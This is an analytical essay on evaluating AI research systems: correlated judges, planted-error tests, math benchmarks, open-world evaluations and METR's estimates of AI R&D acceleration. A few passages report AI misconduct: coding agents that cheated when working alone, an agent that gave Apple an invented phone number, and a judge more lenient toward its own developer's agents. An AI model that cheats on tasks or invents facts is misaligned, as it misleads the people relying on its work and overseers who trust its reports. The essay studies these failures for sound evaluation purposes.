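Adding a second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the second judge has the same error rates as the first, and a submission must pass both. If their errors are independent, they both accept about 8 of the 10 right submissions and 2.5 of the 990 wrong ones, so 77% of the accepted work is right. If the second judge instead accepts half of the wrong submissions that the first accepted, only about 25% is right. If the two judges make exactly the same mistakes, the share that is right stays at 15%, even though they always agree.

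AI judges may make the same mistakes because developers train them in similar ways and on much of the same literature. They may all accept a false claim that resembles a well-known theorem from that literature, for instance. Human referees can share errors too, such as when they all trust the same flawed paper, but a specialist who knows that paper's history may catch an error that several AI judges miss.

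Repeating a judgement with the same model removes only random errors. Lee and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra grade 52 submissions four times each, and it gave 86.5% of them the same overall grade every time, compared with 57.7% when Claude Opus 5.5 was the judge. The more consistent judge isn't necessarily more accurate, because it may be repeating the same errors.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this by regrading 30 of the submissions with Claude Opus 5.5, using the same rubric. It passed 12 of them on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra passed six. The two verdicts differed on eight submissions, so one judge must be wrong on each of those. Running the mistaken judge again would probably not have revealed the error, because when either judge graded the same submission several times, its grades matched on at least 93% of the individual items.

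Claude Opus 5.5 was more lenient than GPT-6 Astra, especially towards Anthropic's agents. The share of items it failed was 8.6 percentage points lower than GPT-6 Astra's for Anthropic's agents, 3.8 points lower for the open-weight agents and 2.2 points lower for OpenAI's. With only 30 submissions, this variation in leniency between the groups could be due to chance. Both judges found the fewest integrity faults in OpenAI's agents and the most in the open-weight ones, so the order of the groups is more reliable than the pass rates. Nobody has determined which judge was right on the eight disputed submissions.

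### Planted errors

An evaluator can measure a judge's false-accept rate by taking work known to be right and introducing mistakes, such as a reversed inequality or a missing case. The share of altered versions the judge accepts estimates f, and the share of unaltered versions it accepts estimates t.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues used this idea to check the numbers in AI papers. Their program looks for each reported number in the agent's result files and scores how well the words around it in the paper match those around it in the files. It then does the same for decoys that differ slightly in the last digits, such as 0.4581 and 0.4585 for 0.4583. The program certifies a number only if its score is high enough and exceeds every decoy's score.

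They tested the program on altered numbers that it had not used as decoys. A simple search for each number anywhere in the files accepted 88% of them, because the files contain so many numbers, while the program accepted 1.3%. Of the 85 certified numbers that people checked by hand, 78 had proper support. However, the program certified only about a quarter of all the claims, and most of the rest turned out to be fine. A number that fails this test needs a closer look, but the failure isn't evidence that the number is false.

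The same experiment casts doubt on one of the study's main conclusions. The researchers found 53 numbers without proper support by hand. For 47 of them, or 89%, the value appeared in the agent's files but described something else, such as a standard deviation where the paper reported a mean. The researchers conclude that agents mostly attach real results to the wrong experiment and rarely invent them. But if 88% of altered numbers match something in the files, an invented number would usually match something too. Some of the 47 clearly look like mix-ups, including results from the wrong model or run. In another case, the only match for a claimed multiplier of 1.57 was a running time of 1.57 seconds, which could easily be a coincidence.

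Testing a judge with planted errors probably overstates how well it catches real ones. An error that an evaluator inserts in a few minutes may be easier to find than a mistake in a real submission, which the system that wrote the submission has already missed. The false-accept rate measured with planted errors is therefore best treated as a lower limit on the rate for real errors.

### Problems solved later

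The evaluator can also store a judge's verdicts and check them against later results. If somebody later disproves a conjecture, every submission that claimed to prove it was wrong, and the evaluator can count how many of those the judge accepted. The systems under test made these errors on their own, so they are better evidence about the judge than planted errors.

A later proof of the conjecture is less informative, because a submission can reach the right conclusion by a faulty argument. An expert still has to read the submission, although a published proof makes that easier. The problems solved first are also likely to be easier than the rest, so the judge's error rates on them may not apply to problems that are still open. The 40 recently solved problems in OpenFrontiers are a possible starting point, as long as neither the judge nor the systems have seen the solutions.

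Evaluators can avoid the wait by using First Proof's unpublished solutions. They could have model judges grade the same solutions that the referees graded, without seeing the referees' reports, and count the disagreements. But the five systems in the third batch produced at most 50 solutions, which is far too few to measure a false-accept rate of a few per cent precisely.

### Audited labels

All these tests depend on the evaluator knowing which work is right, but expert labels can be wrong too. In an experiment described in Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, specialists with doctoral-level training checked claims in AI-written research reports from their own fields. The researchers had secretly included claims whose answers were already known, and the specialists got only 60.8% of these right.

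The researchers then required any AI fact-checker that disagreed with a label to present evidence and a written argument. A human auditor compared these with the reasons for the original label and could change the label. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims had risen to 90.9%. Choosing between two documented arguments seems much easier than searching the literature from scratch.

An audit begins only when the fact-checker and the label disagree, so auditing misses any error they share. The remaining error rate of about 9% is also much too high to measure a success rate of 1%. Auditing is more useful for confirming a short list of accepted solutions, where experts have time to examine every case.

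### Weighting several imperfect objectives

Since every judge is imperfect, the last remedy is to give more weight to those that agree with the others. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, tried this while using AI agents to design programs that solve logic puzzles. The agents wrote 42 objectives, each a formula for scoring a design, and ranked 414 designs by all of them.

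The method compares the rankings from each pair of objectives using Kendall's τ, a correlation that runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. An objective's weight depends on its median correlation with the others and is zero if that median is zero or less. Older objectives also count for less. The final ranking is a weighted average of the individual rankings.

This method can fail when most judges share a bias. For example, three of five judges of research papers might reward length, while the other two reward sound arguments. Suppose their rankings have a correlation of 0.8 within each group and 0 between the groups. Each judge that rewards length then has correlations of 0.8, 0.8, 0 and 0 with the others, so its median is 0.4. Each judge that rewards sound arguments has correlations of 0.8, 0, 0 and 0, so its median is 0. The method therefore ignores both good judges and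 ranks the papers by length.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this blind spot and have another AI agent adjust the weights, but that agent could share the majority's mistake. They measured the largest puzzle size, in variables, at which a design solved more than half of 100 test puzzles within a set budget. The full method reached 1,280, and a version without the adjusting agent reached 905. A single objective written by an expert reached 2,560 in one run but only 640 in another. These are too few runs to establish that the consensus is better than one good objective. The researchers could make this comparison only because a program can check whether a logic puzzle is solved. For research papers, the evaluator would need expert verdicts to find out whether the weights had helped.

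### Habits from operations research

Several practices used to compare heuristics also apply to judged work. Blind comparison matters even more here than for delivery plans, whose length doesn't depend on who measures it. Even with names hidden, a referee may recognise a model's style.

Here too, the evaluator should test the judge on varied cases, as varied as the problems in First Proof and Into the Unknown. First Proof balances its problems across fields, and in about half of the problems in Into the Unknown, the agent has to explore a question instead of beating a baseline.

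Evaluators can fix budgets here too, though they often fix only part of the budget. First Proof allows each system 24 hours but doesn't limit spending, and in the third batch ProofCouncil cost about 52 times as much as GPT-6 Astra. Into the Unknown sets no time limit, and the median run lasted 1.3 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 19.5 hours for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which did much worse. Judges need a fixed budget too, because a referee will find more faults in a day than in an hour.

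Scores for this kind of work don't give a bound on quality or an exact gap from the best possible result. In Into the Unknown, GPT-6 Astra passed 83.6% of the items that concern the scientists' goals and required files, but that doesn't mean its papers were 16.4% short of the best possible ones. A failed item may be only a missing log, or it may invalidate the main result. A paper that passed every item would meet the scientist's minimum requirements, but other papers could still be better.

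## Deciding what the results show about research ability

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, one of Erdős's most famous problems. In July Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers on 372 open problems, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). Each solution shows that some combination of people, software and computing could solve that problem, but it is much weaker evidence about how the same system would do on the next one.

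### What an announcement leaves out

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) points out that most of this evidence did not come from controlled experiments, and names four shortcomings. Developers announce successes but not failures, so nobody can calculate a success rate. They often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much computing they used. The amount of human help is also unclear, and a mathematician who suggests the right lemma may have done the hardest part. Finally, some of the solution may already have been in the literature.

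The last of these is a matter of degree. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that a model may reproduce a published proof, which is no evidence of research ability, or combine known techniques in a new way, which is also how mathematicians solve many problems. They add a fifth shortcoming, that different models rarely attempt the same problems. Without such comparisons, nobody knows which model is best or when models first became able to do this work.

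Tao writes the general claim about AI as a template: some AI tools can do some research tasks in some fields, at some cost, with some supervision and some success rate. People who disagree about whether "AI can do research mathematics" may only be assuming different tools, tasks, levels of supervision or success rates.

OpenAI's October release does fill in one of them. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, so the success rate was about 6%. To compare that rate with another system's, a reader would also need to know how OpenAI chose the problems and how much it spent on each.

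### Five models and 68 conjectures

FrontierMath Erdős sets most of the test conditions in advance. Adamczewski and Bloom let five models attempt each of the 68 conjectures once, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time per attempt. The models worked in the same published harness, without human help or internet access, though they could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. No solution to any of the conjectures was known in August 2026, so the models could not have memorised one.

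A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, solved none. One of Astra's solutions, which cost $218, disproved a conjecture about how many colours certain infinite graphs need. The other, which cost $247, proved a conjecture about the prime factors of sums. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives Bloom's rough estimate that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

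The budgets were less equal than intended. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness used GPT-5.6 Sol's, which were about half as high. As a result, Astra's failed attempts cost $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated every cost and excluded a third solution, which had cost $405. They could not correct for the effect on Astra's pacing. When Astra had actually spent $300, the harness showed about $140 remaining, and Astra might have worked differently with the correct figure.

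A score of two against zero would be weak evidence for ranking Astra above any one of the others. A model with an even chance of solving each of those two problems would miss both a quarter of the time. Further attempts make luck a poor explanation for Astra's own result, however. Adamczewski and Bloom ran the same version again, with larger budgets and other changes to the set-up, and it solved both problems every time:

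| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, on sets whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74, on colouring infinite graphs | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126, on prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548, on trees inside graphs | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571, on growth rates in graph theory | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

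On a first reading, Adamczewski and Bloom think that the six disproofs of problem 74 use three different arguments between them, and that the four proofs of problem 126 also use three. Astra's success on these problems therefore didn't depend on finding one particular idea.

### A 3% score and 17 solved problems

By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems (25%) had been solved. Epoch AI counts every solution, whether or not AI was involved, and many came from OpenAI's October release. The 25% therefore combines the results of everyone who tried, with any model, method and budget, unlike the 3%, which is the success rate of one model under one set of rules.

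The outside solvers probably had something more than extra attempts, such as a stronger model, more computing per attempt or human help. Extra attempts alone could explain a difference of this size if every attempt had a 3% chance on every problem, since ten independent attempts at each would solve 1 − 0.97^10, or 26%, which is about 18 problems. But the chances seem to have been far from equal. On the 61 problems that Astra attempted more than once, 192 completed attempts produced 14 successes, all on the same five problems. Successes spread at random would have covered about 13 problems. Another ten attempts of the same kind would therefore probably have solved few of the remaining problems.

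They could also find a proof first and formalise it later, while in FrontierMath Erdős a single budget has to cover both. The AI-generated disproof of the unit distance conjecture was 18 pages long in prose, but Epoch AI reports that the Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

Spending more produces additional solutions, but each one tends to cost more. The benchmark run cost Astra's evaluators roughly $10,000 per solved problem at the intended budget. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000 and solved five problems, which is more than $44,000 per problem, although some of that money went to solving the same problem again.

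The 17 solutions will make later scores harder to interpret. For models trained on data from after October 2026, a date cut-off would leave only 51 problems on which to compare all models. That would exclude both of Astra's benchmark solutions and reduce its score to zero. The remaining problems are also probably harder than average, so a better model could easily score below 3% on them.

### Who won, and why

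In the 1995 article *Testing Heuristics: We Have It All Wrong*, the operations researcher John Hooker complained that researchers mostly ran competitions between algorithms, which show which one is faster but not why. Hooker proposed controlled experiments like those in other sciences, where the researcher changes one factor, holds the rest fixed and measures the effect. Hooker thought competitions were suitable for developing products but not for research.

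By this standard FrontierMath Erdős is a well-run competition. It provides good evidence that Astra did best, but the scores can't show whether this was because Astra had better mathematical ideas, wrote better Lean or managed its budget more sensibly.

Adamczewski had run a controlled experiment on OEIS Open, an earlier benchmark of 492 conjectures about whole-number sequences. Adamczewski and Bloom report that one version of the agent could delegate work to other agents and keep notes, and another had the offline collection of papers, but neither did better than a basic agent with minimal tools. They kept both features in FrontierMath Erdős anyway because later models may make better use of them.

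An evaluator can vary human help in the same way. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, describe a test in which two coding agents tried to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed and cheated when they worked alone, but one succeeded with human guidance. A reader who heard only about the success would greatly overestimate what that agent could do alone.

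Prior knowledge is harder to vary, because a model keeps what it learned in training. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes the mathematician Peter Sarnak's "AlphaZero Test", in which a theorem prover would have to decide the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, with no outside data or theory. Pierre Deligne proved the conjecture in the 1970s using advanced algebraic geometry, so the evaluator would know the answer and would be testing whether a system could reach it without the theory that people had built.

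One factor may matter only when another is present. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how much the gaps in Lean's library hold a model back. The model attempts 40 theorems, first with the ordinary library and then with an extended one that contains all the background results it needs, and does so at two budgets. In this invented example it proves the following numbers of theorems:

| | $100 per theorem | $300 per theorem |
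|---|---|---|
| Ordinary library | 4 | 6 |
| Extended library | 5 | 14 |

The extended library adds one theorem at a budget of $100 and eight at $300. An evaluator who had tested only the smaller budget would have concluded that the library hardly mattered. The tools that made no difference on OEIS Open might also help at a larger budget.

Such an experiment also needs problems that the system solves some of the time. If a model solves only two problems out of 68, removing a useful tool can lower its score by at most two. Recently proved theorems suit this purpose better than open problems, as long as the model's training data did not include the proofs. The system's proofs do not need to be new, because the aim is to explain its performance.

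### When the record is the result

Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) argue in *Progress over Points* that benchmarks should use tasks on which any improvement is itself a scientific advance, and that ranking models shouldn't be their main purpose. Their example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. Between June 2024 and August 2025, the record fell from 45 minutes to just under three.

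Jin and colleagues gave the record program to a system based on OpenEvolve, which used OpenAI's o3 model to write about 900 variations. The fastest acceptable one took 172.7 seconds, compared with 175.2 for the record, mainly because it stored some large matrices at lower precision. The 2.5-second gain was respectable, since the previous human improvement had been 1.5 seconds. To prevent cheating, the harness supplied its own data and its own formula for the model's error, which also ruled out legitimate improvements to that formula.

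This view is attractive because a faster training program is useful whoever wrote it, and the five shortcomings matter much less. But the result needs more checking than a packing of circles. Training involves chance, and the winning program's error was 3.280, exactly the maximum allowed. The best of 900 programs may have met the standard partly by luck, so an evaluator should rerun it several times. The result's scientific value also depends on whether the same change speeds up the training of larger models. Jin and colleagues note that earlier ideas from the speedrun, such as a training method called Muon, have spread beyond it.

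The task provides weaker evidence about which model is the best researcher. In shorter searches, Claude Sonnet 4 led with 173.3 seconds, followed by GPT-5 with 174.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 174.8. But Claude wrote many programs that didn't work, and Jin and colleagues suspected that GPT-5 might have overtaken it in a longer search. They describe such comparisons as a means rather than the end.

### A few long tasks, read closely

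Kapoor and colleagues object to benchmarks because a task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train on, so scores can rise faster than general ability. Scores can also be too low, for instance if a CAPTCHA blocks an agent that could have done the rest of the task.

Some researchers recommend also using "open-world evaluations", which consist of one task or a handful, each of which would take a person days or weeks, preferably in the real world. People may help the agent past incidental obstacles if they record when and why. The evaluators then read the logs to find out what the agent did, instead of relying on an average score.

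In the evaluators' first test, an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 had to publish an iPhone app. It wrote a simple breathing app and submitted it within 45 minutes, and Apple approved the app ten days later. The agent needed unplanned help once, when it could not find login details it already had. It also gave Apple an invented phone number, which the evaluators noticed only when they read the logs. A pass-or-fail score would not have shown either problem. The test cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and the logs showed that the agent spent nearly all the rest checking whether Apple had replied.

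A single success shows that something is possible, which is enough for an early warning, and Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the risk of automated spam a month before they published. But one success doesn't show how often a system would succeed. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that another run could go differently, that nobody can reproduce the conditions exactly and that the method is unsuitable for comparing agents. The logs of a long task can also run to hundreds of millions of tokens, too many for anyone to read in full. In *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), Epoch AI expects more such evaluations, possibly as repeated case studies. Repetition would help show how much results vary between runs, but it would cost more.

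### Choosing the question

In nearly all the evaluations described so far, a person chose the problem. Adamczewski and Bloom concede that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, although Erdős was as famous for his questions as for his theorems. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds discovering the right lemmas much harder than proving them and describes research as looking for the most basic situation that people don't understand.

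FrontierMath Erdős tests only one of the two skills Litt mentions. To prove a hard conjecture without help, a system has to find its own lemmas, but it doesn't have to find the basic situation that nobody understands, because Bloom has already picked the conjectures.

Tao adds that solving a problem is only the start of a longer process. Somebody also has to verify the solution and explain it, other mathematicians have to absorb it, and eventually it should become part of the standard theory. These goals used to advance together, so the number of solved problems was a fair guide to all of them. That may change if AI companies optimise for the number alone. Lean can take over the verification, but it can't measure whether anyone has understood the proof.

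Testing how well models choose questions requires judges. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from METR, includes tasks of this kind. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Two tasks can't establish a general weakness, and which evaluations a METR researcher finds useful is a matter of taste. But unlike a high score on set problems, these results are direct evidence about judgement.

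### From benchmark scores to the pace of research

The difference matters when people use scores on well-specified tasks to estimate how much AI is speeding up research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks on it, examined internal data on models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

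It is more certain that progress has sped up than that its speed has doubled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range for the speedup as roughly 1.3 to 3. Lorica reports that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The doubling also refers to progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lewis argues that this index ranks models well but may not measure the size of the gaps between them, which the claim "twice as fast" depends on. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

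Finding the cause requires another step. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing for their experiments, and that counting this separately reduces AI's share to less than half. One model that Tadepalli uses makes progress proportional to

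(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

If effective labour and computing both double, progress doubles. If AI doubles effective labour but computing stays the same, progress rises by only 46%, since 2^0.55 is about 1.46. The benchmark scores would be the same under either explanation, so they can't show which is correct. Hooker's remedy would be to give teams equal computing and let only some of them use AI, though a company racing its competitors is unlikely to agree.

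The last step is to infer from results on well-defined tasks how much AI speeds up research as a whole. Suppose that half the time on a project goes into coding and running tests, and the other half into deciding what to try. If AI makes the first half ten times as fast, the project takes 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 of the original time, so it is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding and testing took no time at all, the project would only be twice as fast. A laboratory might avoid this limit by testing far more ideas and choosing them less carefully, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. METR's evidence supports a real speed-up in the kind of work that benchmarks resemble, but it is much less informative about how well AI can choose what to work on.

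### A model report

Even a short evaluation report can let readers judge claims like these. In this invented example, an agent called X tries to improve H, a published heuristic for delivery routes.

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Question | Can X improve H on new instances, and does it do better than automatic tuning? |
| System | X with a named model version, November 2026; public harness; no internet access |
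| Task | Minimise total distance for vans of limited capacity, using double precision and ten minutes on one processor core per instance |
| Human help | One published prompt that suggests no technique; one restart after a server failure |
| Attempts and budget | 20 runs of up to $100 and 24 hours, with one final program from each |
| Instances | 50 public ones for development; 100 for scoring, generated after the last run, with 500 to 1,000 customers, half of them clustered |
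| Checker | Recalculates every load and distance; rejected all 200 faulty plans in a trial |
| Baselines | H unchanged; H after automatic tuning of its settings, in 20 runs at the same cost |
| Failures | Three of X's 20 programs crashed or overloaded a van; each counts as no improvement, because a firm would keep using H |
| Result | Routes 0.40% shorter than H's for X and 0.30% shorter for tuning; difference 0.10 points, standard error 0.06 |
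| Bound | H's routes average 3.1% above a proved lower bound, and X's 2.7% |
| Controlled experiment | In 20 more runs, X could not test its code before submitting it, and the improvement fell to 0.08% |
| Earlier work | A specialist found the main idea of 12 of the 17 working programs in a 2023 article that the model may have seen in training |
| Records | All programs, logs and individual results are public |
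| Conclusion | X can improve H on instances of this kind, and most of the gain depends on testing its code. The results don't establish that X beats automatic tuning, has new ideas or can choose a problem worth solving |

Counting the three failed programs in the table changes the answer to the opening question. Without them, X's average improvement would be 0.47% instead of 0.40%, and its lead over automatic tuning would grow from 0.10 to 0.17 percentage points, nearly three standard errors. A reader would then probably conclude that X had won.
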